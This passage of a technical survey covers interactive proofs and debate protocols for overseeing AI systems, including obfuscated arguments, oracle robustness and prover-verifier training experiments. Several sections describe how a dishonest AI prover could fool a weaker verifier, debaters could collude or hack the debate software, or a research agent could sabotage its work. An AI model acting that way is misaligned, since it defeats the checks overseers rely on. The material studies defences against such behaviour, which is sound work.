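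Each of the d levels is allowed an error of at most ε/d, so the prover's committed list is still within ε of a true run. The longer chain of proofs multiplies the number of questions to the lawyer by roughly d.

### How many verdicts to check

Cryptography makes the protocol simpler. The prover commits to the complete list of questions and answers in a hash tree, then uses Kilian's argument to show that the list is consistent with the circuit and makes the circuit output 1. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries, has the prover open them, and asks the lawyer those questions. The protocol works for follow-up questions without checksums because the hash tree prevents the prover from changing the list.

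If 1 percent of the committed answers are false, a random check misses them with probability 0.99. The probability that 459 independent checks all miss them is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1 percent. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 200 here, and these all miss with a probability of about 13 percent. They need only a total error below one half, because repetition can then reduce that error.

The number of checks depends on the fraction of false answers, not on the length of the contract. The same 459 checks are enough for 10,000 passages or for a million, but if only 0.1 percent of the answers are false, the verifier needs 4,603 checks for the same confidence. To find a single false answer among 10,000 with 99 percent probability, a lawyer has to read 9,900 passages.

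Chen and colleagues prove four results. In the table, ℓ is the number of oracle gates, d the number of levels, D the depth of the circuit, n the length of the input, and 2^−σ the permitted error. The entries are orders of magnitude and leave out logarithmic factors, the length of a question and the size of the cryptographic keys.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Verifier's time |
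|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no follow-up questions | Any prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust computation, follow-up questions allowed | Any prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust computation, follow-up questions allowed | Provers who cannot break the hash function | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Any computation, low-degree oracle | Provers who cannot solve a certain lattice problem | 1 | log n | n |

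The first two protocols save the lawyer's time more than the computer's. A larger ε reduces the number of questions but increases the term εℓD, which counts ordinary computation. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a verdict costs several dollars and a billion computer steps cost almost nothing.

For a simple contract review, however, the verifier hardly needs a prover. If the question is whether at least 95 percent of the passages are acceptable, a lawyer can read a random sample and estimate the acceptable share. The prover becomes useful when the verifier can't work out alone which questions to ask, as in a long review with many follow-ups, or when combining the answers takes a lot of computation.

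### One question for an algebraic oracle

The result in the last row of the table assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field and that the verifier can query it at any field element, including ones that correspond to no real question. These assumptions replace the robustness requirement.

For example, let the oracle be O(x) = x² modulo 101, and suppose the circuit's questions are 3 and then 5. The prover encodes the questions in the polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1, which equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2. It encodes the answers in F(z) = O(G(z)) = 4z² + 4z + 1, which equals 9 and 25 at the same points. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's argument to show that the circuit outputs 1 with these questions and answers.

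A cheat who wants the second answer to be 26 could commit to 4z² + 5z instead, which gives 9 and 26. Suppose the verifier picks the random point z = 7. The cheat must reveal G(7) = 15 and the value of its polynomial at 7, which is 29 modulo 101. The verifier asks the oracle about 15, receives 23, and rejects. As in sum-check, a lie about one answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so in a field as large as the protocol requires, one query at a random point has a negligible chance of missing the lie.

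Chen and colleagues suggest that a database, such as the web, could be an oracle of this kind, because the standard extension used above for O(7, 20) can turn any table of bits into a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so someone the verifier trusts has to compute it. An ordinary search engine doesn't do this.

A more basic difficulty with human judgement is that the verifier's single question would almost never correspond to a real passage, so a lawyer could not answer it. Nobody has shown that human verdicts on real passages follow a low-degree polynomial either. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which they leave as an open problem.

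### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of verdicts isn't very meaningful. Where a task lacks robustness, they suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

The contract example fits this assumption poorly, although Chen and colleagues use it themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose it because a single character can matter, and they mention companies and governments that lost millions through misplaced commas. If every passage has to be right, changing one verdict changes the output, so the computation isn't robust for any useful ε.

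Majority votes don't solve this problem. If three lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, they give 30,000 answers. Two false answers about the same passage are still enough to change the result, so ε has to be below 2 in 30,000. The verifier would then need more than 30,000 random checks, three times the work of having one lawyer read the entire contract. The votes protect against careless lawyers but don't help a verifier who wants to skip most of the passages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by adding a second prover who gains by pointing out the bad passage.

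In discussing the conditions for a related debate protocol, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the 2024 paper, mentions that one can also create redundancy by extending the problem to polynomials over a finite field. This gives independent evidence for each answer at many points. He calls the approach silly and rules it out by requiring that the honest prover know how to answer the questions. For a lawyer's verdict on a 1,000-bit passage, a single value of the extension would again depend on 2¹⁰⁰⁰ verdicts.

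Tasks that measure overall quality are a better fit, such as checking whether a model's translations of 100,000 sentences are mostly good or whether a filter removes most spam. The formal definition is still demanding, because it requires robustness on every input. If at least 95 percent of a contract's passages must be acceptable, a contract with exactly 95 percent can fail when one verdict changes. Even in such borderline cases, an accepted proof shows, with high probability, that the contract could be made to pass by changing at most a fraction ε of the verdicts. With ε = 1 percent, the lawyer would approve at least 94 percent of the passages.

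Tolerating ordinary human error is also easier than tolerating a dishonest prover, who can choose where to place the false answers. Suppose a review combines 59,049 verdicts in groups of three by majority, then combines those results in groups of three, and so on for ten levels. If all the correct verdicts are "yes" and a random 30 percent of the recorded ones are wrong, the final result will almost certainly still be "yes". But a prover can reverse it by placing just 1,024 false answers, or 1.7 percent, because changing two of a group's three members is enough to change its result. Evidence that a review tolerates careless reviewers therefore doesn't show that it is as robust as the protocols require.

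Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) give no measurements of this kind. They list identifying which realistic tasks satisfy their assumption as future work.

### What the prover and verifier must already know

The protocols also require a prover that can predict the oracle. An honest model that mispredicts 1 percent of the lawyer's verdicts would fail at least one of 459 checks more than 99 percent of the time, so the verifier would reject a true claim. To pass all the checks 95 percent of the time, the model could mispredict only about one verdict in 9,000. Lawyers themselves may be less consistent than that, but Chen and colleagues treat the oracle as a fixed function, which always gives the same answer to the same question.

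A designer could allow some mismatches if the computation is robust enough. If it tolerates false answers to 5 percent of questions and an honest model gets 1 percent wrong, then in 459 checks the verifier would find, on average, about five mismatches for the honest model and at least 23 for a prover who exceeds the tolerance. The verifier could set a limit between the two.

Errors that people share are harder to deal with. If most lawyers overlook a certain kind of loophole, the oracle approves it, and an honest proof correctly shows that it did. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the UK institute's work on debate and Anthropic's research agenda treat systematic human error as a weak point. Irving asks separately whether training leads to a slightly altered version of the full review and whether every such version would be safe. Systematic bias can make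 some of these versions unsafe before any protocol is used. He is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because the people who judge new safety methods tend to be optimistic about them.

Finally, the verifier must have a description of the computation, even if it is too weak to run the computation itself. For the review, the description must specify which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore doesn't cover tasks that nobody knows how to do, and they ask whether protocols for such tasks are possible.

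Someone therefore has to design the contract review in advance. A review that shows the lawyer one passage at a time will never reveal that passage 12 contradicts passage 4,800, however many verdicts the verifier checks. Asking about each pair of passages would add about 50 million questions, and a single contradiction would change only one answer.

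## Debate between two provers, and arguments whose flaw cannot be found

A second prover can save the lawyer most of this reading. If a contract contains one bad clause, a rival prover who gains by exposing it can read all 10,000 passages and point to it. The lawyer then has to judge only that passage.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models through contests of this kind. Two models, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but each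 model has to choose statements that can survive the other's attack.

The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true with human judges is an empirical question. For a judge who follows a fixed procedure, Irving and colleagues proved which problems debate can settle.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Like Shamir's proof, the argument relies on translating every problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula. In a debate about this formula, Alice chooses the values of the variables marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. The judge then checks whether the chosen values satisfy the rest of the formula. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob chooses, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice chooses. So when both play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge gets the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

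A counting example shows what the second prover contributes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

| Range | Alice's numbers for the two halves | True numbers | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
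| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only checks that each pair adds up to the previous claim and, at the end, that 15 is not prime. A debate about all numbers of up to 100 bits would take 100 rounds and still need only one primality test.

Splitting a count this way fails with a single prover, and sum-check needs random field elements to fix it. In a debate, Bob replaces the random elements, and the last question is always about an actual number or passage. The judge can put that question to a person, so the result relativises. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that competing provers therefore still work in the setting where IP=PSPACE fails.

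However, soundness now depends on Bob. A sum-check verifier catches a false count on its own, but a debate judge catches it only if Bob picks a half whose count is wrong every time. To do that, he must count the primes himself. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps for numbers of up to n bits, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 100 bits.

### Checking one gate out of a trillion

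In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their main tool is cross-examination, which works as follows for a circuit whose gates each have two inputs.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, including the final output.
2. Bob either accepts this record or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.
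3. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob named, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate's value is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

For example, suppose a circuit computes "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ and x₂)" for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The correct values are 1 for the "or" gate, 0 for the inner "and" gate and 0 for the output. If Alice claims that the output is 1, she can give the inner "and" gate the false value 1, which doesn't follow from its inputs, 1 and 0. Or she can leave that gate at 0, but then the output doesn't follow from its own inputs, which are also 1 and 0. A false output always means that at least one gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob only has to name that gate.

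The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. For a million-bit input and a circuit with 10¹² gates, the square of the input length, this bound is about 43 bits, 40 of which are for the number of a gate. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is the minimum for any function that depends on its whole input, and the theorem does not guarantee it for a circuit this large.

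The same method shortens other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would pick the winner, and Bob names one wrong step. This lets a judge decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong up to a third of the time must read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

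These bounds count only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write down a trillion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theorems assume that both have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how much a judge would have to read if they didn't.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw a debater of equal ability cannot find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had arisen naturally in earlier experiments and credits Barnes with the following example.

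Let x be the product of two large secret primes, and suppose that Alice claims x is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both Alice and her opponent, Bob, that x is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. One of these ten claims must be false. Bob has to say which, and Alice then divides that range into ten.

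Bob can factor a small number such as 8,051 into 83 and 97, then expose the lie by picking the range that contains one of them in each round. If the number is a product of two 200-digit primes, nobody can factor it today, so Bob has to guess. With 200 rounds of ten ranges each, he would reach a factor about once in 10²⁰⁰ debates.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She needs no more ability than Bob to win, because dividing up the ranges is easy and finding the factor is hard. The judge could decide to distrust arguments of this form, but the same argument would be correct if x were prime. Bob fails to name a false step whether x is prime or composite, so the judge learns nothing from his failure.

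The theorem about PSPACE remains true, since a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor x. But it doesn't apply to a debate between two real models of equal strength, where the dishonest side may have the easier task.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through the steps and names one that is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. In a contract review, Bob predicts the lawyer's verdict on all 10,000 passages, and the lawyer actually gives a verdict on only one.

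Alice cannot use the factoring trick here, because a complete list of possible factors of a 400-digit number would have about 10²⁰⁰ entries. Any argument that she can write is short enough for Bob to read. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most time proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human verdicts stays constant however long the argument is.

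This works for any task where people could check the solution by reading a full record of the reasoning, even if the solution is a plan that Alice proposes herself. It doesn't work when that record would be too long to write. As in single-prover protocols, both debaters also have to predict human verdicts accurately.

People often disagree, so the paper also treats their verdicts as random, a case Irving and colleagues had left open. In a simulation with random events, Alice could choose events that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely together, such as a hundred coins all landing heads. The 2024 protocol prevents this because neither side can choose the random numbers alone.

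Suppose Alice says that 75 percent of people would call a study flawed. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if a person had called the study flawed. The result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 as long as at least one debater chooses at random. If Bob thinks that 75 percent is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of real people.

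The number of verdicts required depends on a constant K. If the probabilities of individual verdicts change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. K is small for an average over many people and very large for the question of whether an odd number of them said yes. The number of verdicts grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean with different constants.

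### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, is meant for arguments too long to write out. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true, instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then has to choose a sub-claim that Bob estimated wrongly and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

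In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. This agrees with his earlier statement that x is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she must pick a range at random. Nine times out of ten, the range contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats this in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Since her reward is proportional to his error, a flaw that neither side can find now benefits Bob.

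For an honest Alice to be able to win, her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each recorded answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Without this condition, a dishonest Bob could spread a large error over many sub-claims, so that none of his estimates is far wrong. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice's gain when she exposes Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

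Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least a certain reward, and that a frequently dishonest Alice earns less. The second result holds even if her arguments are unstable. It has three limitations:

- It concerns the average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong decision on a particular one.
- Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update of Alice.
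- Bob may need far more computing power than Alice. The bound contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each step. This is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find Bob's strategy either. It shows only that a suitable strategy exists, because its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers, which nobody could compute in a realistic time. Training would have to find the strategy by other means. The first version of the paper also contained an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and became coauthors.

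### Objecting to a fragile argument

The same three researchers, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, then designed a protocol without most of these limitations. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts with an AI agent that has written a social science paper. One of the paper's claims holds if a majority of the published studies on a question are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the studies are sound and support it.

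If the majority verdict is false, at most half of the studies really support the claim. Alice listed two thirds of them as supporting it, so she must be lying about at least one sixth of all studies, which is at least a quarter of her list. Bob can pick a study from the list at random and catch a lie with probability at least 1/4, without knowing which studies she lied about.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, a single lie is enough to produce a false majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The table compares these cases.

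| Studies that Alice says support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the majority verdict is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The number ρ in the last column is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument, a measure of how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn the conclusion. It is defined for any rule for combining answers, not only majority votes. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they all changed. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible.

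Bob then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total weight of ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

If 66 of the 99 studies are listed, each listed study gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. The weights need not be equal. Suppose the conclusion also depends on one key measurement being correct. That sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, and the total rises to about 4.9. Bob then checks the measurement about one time in five and otherwise picks a study. If he chose evenly among all 67 sub-claims, he would catch a lie about the measurement only one time in 67.

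Li and colleagues' protocol uses this calculation in every round. The parties first agree on a limit for ρ and rules for combining answers.

1. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must lead to the claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it exceeds the limit, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random according to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
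4. After d levels, a human judge decides whether Alice's last answer is correct.

The right to object prevents Alice from hiding one lie among many fragile sub-claims. If her original claim is false, each round leads to another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, so she loses the debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim if she loses even once.

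With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρᵈ is 4⁵ = 1,024. To catch a false claim with 99 percent probability, the judge needs about 4,700 debates, each ending in one human verdict. This is a lot of work for one claim, but far less than judging every question at the bottom of the full tree. If each step has 99 sub-claims, there are 99⁵, or about 9.5×10⁹, such questions.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives this guarantee for every individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice. He still has to calculate the weights, which is easy for a majority vote but may require considering up to 2ᑫ sets of answers for an irregular combining rule.

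| Protocol | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Debaters with unlimited computing power | The right answer to every question in PSPACE |
| Doubly efficient debate (2024) | A complete argument short enough to write out | Honest side wins in polynomial time, even against an unlimited liar |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A stable argument with few sub-claims per step | Honesty pays on average over many questions |
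| Li and colleagues (2026) | A stable argument in which Alice knows the answers | A false claim fails with probability at least 1/ρᵈ on every question |

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that nearly matches this upper bound. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, which sees the complete tree of sub-claims and can talk to Alice without limit. If every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, the checker still needs a number of answers proportional to ρᵈ.

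The proof compares two versions of human judgement that differ in a few verdicts, so that Alice's claim is true in one and false in the other. For any checker that asks m questions, there is a set of verdicts that would overturn the claim if changed, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it gets the same answers in both versions. With ρᵈ = 1,024, a checker that asks 100 questions can tell the versions apart less than 10 percent of the time. To be right 99 percent of the time in both, it needs at least 1,004 questions.

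The lower bound counts the verdicts that Bob predicts for himself as well as those the lawyer gives. In the contract review, Bob predicts 10,000 verdicts before he picks a passage for the lawyer. The bound applies to the total work of finding a flaw, not to the lawyer's share of it, so it does not contradict doubly efficient debate, in which the lawyer answers just one question.

The result holds when the parties can only query human judgement as a black box. The ε-robust computations of Chen and colleagues satisfy a special case of the same condition, with ρ of at most about 1/ε. To go further, a protocol would have to use some other property of human judgement. IP=PSPACE shows how much a verifier gains from access to a formula, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement in the same way. They suggest that a protocol might instead use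 Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### Unequal or colluding debaters

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They reply that one model can play both sides. Any remaining advantage from speaking first is measurable, and the judge can remove it by holding a second debate with the order reversed.

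This makes the debaters equal, but two copies of a model also have the same blind spots. If neither copy recognises a certain kind of bad clause, Bob won't point to it in a doubly efficient debate. The protocol of Li and colleagues is less vulnerable, because Bob chooses at random and doesn't need to recognise the lie. However, it requires more of an honest Alice, because the judge rejects her true claim if just one of 4,700 debates ends at a sub-claim that she got wrong.

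The theorems also all describe what good strategies can achieve, but training may not find those strategies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. They are that the agent has become good at the debate game, that playing well implies being mostly honest, that the agent remains honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The first claim requires some guarantee that training explored enough strategies.

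Two able debaters could also collude by agreeing not to expose each other. Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both models when both are honest would make this danger worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, so the models could tell matching lies and both be rewarded. When one side's gain is the other's loss, Bob always gets more reward by exposing Alice than by staying silent.

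This reply assumes that the rewards stay as the designers set them and that both models try to win. Irving and colleagues consider a model that hacks the debate software so that both sides win forever. The other model could win by reporting the attempt, but the researchers are uneasy about relying on this. If debates are safe only because neither model tries such a hack, one large departure from honest play could make them unsafe.

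Li and colleagues' protocol provides a stronger reply, although they don't present it as one. Bob only calculates weights and picks a sub-claim at random. When the combining rule is explicit, an ordinary trusted program can do both, so Alice has no second model to collude with. In an informal debate, someone still has to judge whether the sub-claims support the conclusion, and a program may not be able to.

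### True claims that only fragile arguments support

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues both reject true claims for which nobody has a stable argument, even when both debaters know the claims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that their protocol errs on the side of safety, because it cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They add that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training rewards her for finding it.

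This defence is convincing for a review of scientific studies, where a verdict of 50 to 49 is weak evidence anyway. It is less convincing for contracts, software and mathematical proofs, in which one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose all 10,000 passages of a contract have to be right. If Alice lists them all in one step, ρ is 10,000, and Bob will object under any useful limit. She can avoid the objection by repeatedly splitting the contract in half, so that each step has a ρ of only 2. But reaching a single passage takes 14 steps, and 2¹⁴ is 16,384, so finding one bad passage would take at least as much work as reading the whole contract.

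Other methods cover some of these cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the less precise ones. Doubly efficient debate can handle the contract, because Alice can write out the whole review. Neither method helps if the argument is fragile, is too long to write out, and has no short formal proof.

The conference agent's claim that no timetable exists may be of this kind. Alice can divide it into 32 sub-claims, each saying that no timetable exists with the first talk in a particular room at a particular time. All 32 must be true, so ρ is 32. With 200 talks there are 200 levels, and ρᵈ is about 10³⁰¹, the same as the number of possible assignments. In a simpler debate, Bob could refute the claim by producing a timetable. But if he doesn't produce one, the organiser learns only that Bob failed to find one.

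## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

The theorems about debate assume that both sides play well and that the judge follows the rules. Researchers have tested both assumptions with trained neural networks and, less often, with people. The results depend largely on who does the checking, because a short program carries out its checks exactly, but a language model or a tired person may not.

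### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a model to prove to a hand-written program that its answers are correct. They call such a model self-proving. They tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both (for 84 and 30, it is 6).

The model's proof consists of two more numbers, which here could be −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so it can't be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no proof would exist, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, whoever sends it.

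Amit and colleagues describe two training methods:

- **Transcript learning.** The model learns to imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted. For common divisors, an ordinary program can produce as many of these as the trainer needs.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.** The model writes an answer and a proof, and the trainer runs the verifier. The trainer adjusts the weights only if the verifier accepts.

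The second method adjusts the model only after a successful attempt, so a model that succeeded once in a million attempts would need about a million attempts for a single adjustment. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training on transcripts first and then with feedback.

The prover was a small network with about six million parameters, and the verifier did only a few lines of arithmetic. A baseline model trained on answers alone nearly always found the right divisor but could not prove it. Transcript learning produced a model that proved about 60 percent of its answers, and verifier feedback raised this to 78 percent. Transcripts that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, producing a model that proved about 96 percent of its answers.

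Even the model that proved only 60 percent of its answers was almost always right, so most of the answers the verifier rejected were correct and lacked only a proof.

Soundness here holds for every question, while completeness is an average over questions. Guaranteeing completeness for every question would require a network that never makes a mistake. Let s be the highest probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, over all questions, answers and provers. Let β be the probability that the model convinces the verifier on a question drawn at random from a given source. On questions from that source, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. Since s depends only on the verifier, while β also depends on the model and the source, β may fall sharply if users ask about much larger numbers than the model saw in training, but s stays the same.

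Common divisors are easy to compute, so this experiment avoids the problem of an honest prover needing too much time. For harder tasks, Amit and colleagues suggest working backwards. To train a model to produce a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1, a trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. This avoids factoring p − 1, which is hard in general. The training examples must also resemble the questions users will ask. A trainer could similarly build impossible timetables around known contradictions, but a model trained on them might not be able to prove anything about a real conference.

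Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds after a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the length of the proof and ε is the permitted failure rate. The theorem assumes that the training objective has no local maximum below its global maximum, which is not true of neural networks in general.

They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which many developers now use for language models, as an implementation of their second method. The verifiers in such training are often weaker than the one for common divisors. For example, an incorrect program can pass a set of tests.

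### Verifiers that learn

For most tasks, nobody can write a verifier by hand. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which both the prover and the verifier are neural networks. The prover sends one message, and the verifier, which learns which messages to trust, makes the decision.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models and school mathematics in 2024. A small verifier learned to grade solutions, while larger provers learned either to help it or to trick it into accepting wrong solutions. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. People with limited time also found the helpful prover's solutions easier to check.

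Hammond and Adam-Day show that, for some problems, the verifier and prover in the one-message game can both play optimally without forming a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be optimal play. In their own version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. They prove that valid proof systems then correspond to equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the verifier minimises its error on the worst possible input.

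Training only approximates this, because the verifier learns from a finite set of labelled examples and mostly reduces its average error. Hammond and Adam-Day tested how much of the benefit remains.

Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points are the same apart from their labels. Verifiers that were too small to solve this alone became nearly perfect when they could question a prover. Debate and the one-message game brought no improvement, which Hammond and Adam-Day attribute mainly to the task. It has a simple solution: the verifier picks a point in one network and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. The one-message game doesn't allow such a question, and the method is harder to learn with two provers.

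The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a written specification. For each problem, the researchers used one correct solution and one with a subtle bug that a model had inserted, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and both were trained over eight rounds. The baseline was GPT-4o-mini trained to judge programs without a prover.

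Every protocol did somewhat better than the baseline. The largest gain, around 11 percent, came from questioning either one prover or two provers that could not communicate. Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. The protocol with two separate provers had the fewest.

One of the failures came from training the models only on dialogues in which the verifier had guessed correctly. A verifier that began by rejecting most programs was therefore trained mainly on correct rejections, and learned to reject even more. This affected debate and the baseline. When the researchers replaced some of the guesses with the true labels, the baseline became much more accurate, while the interactive protocols' accuracy changed little on average. Some of the protocols' original advantage over the baseline therefore came from the baseline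 being badly trained.

The worst-case results improved for every protocol after this change. But they cover only a set of test programs and provers from the same training run, whereas soundness requires protection against every prover. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods are far from ready to enforce safety in complex applications. They also point out that the methods train a powerful model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one.

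### Untrained language models in both roles

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) asked whether existing models can fill these roles without further training.

1. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim and may change its answer.
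4. If the verifier has not decided after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The protocol is useful if these answers are right more often than the rest. The table gives results for 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many academic subjects.

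| Prover and verifier | Test | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Flash-Lite | GPQA | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
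| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

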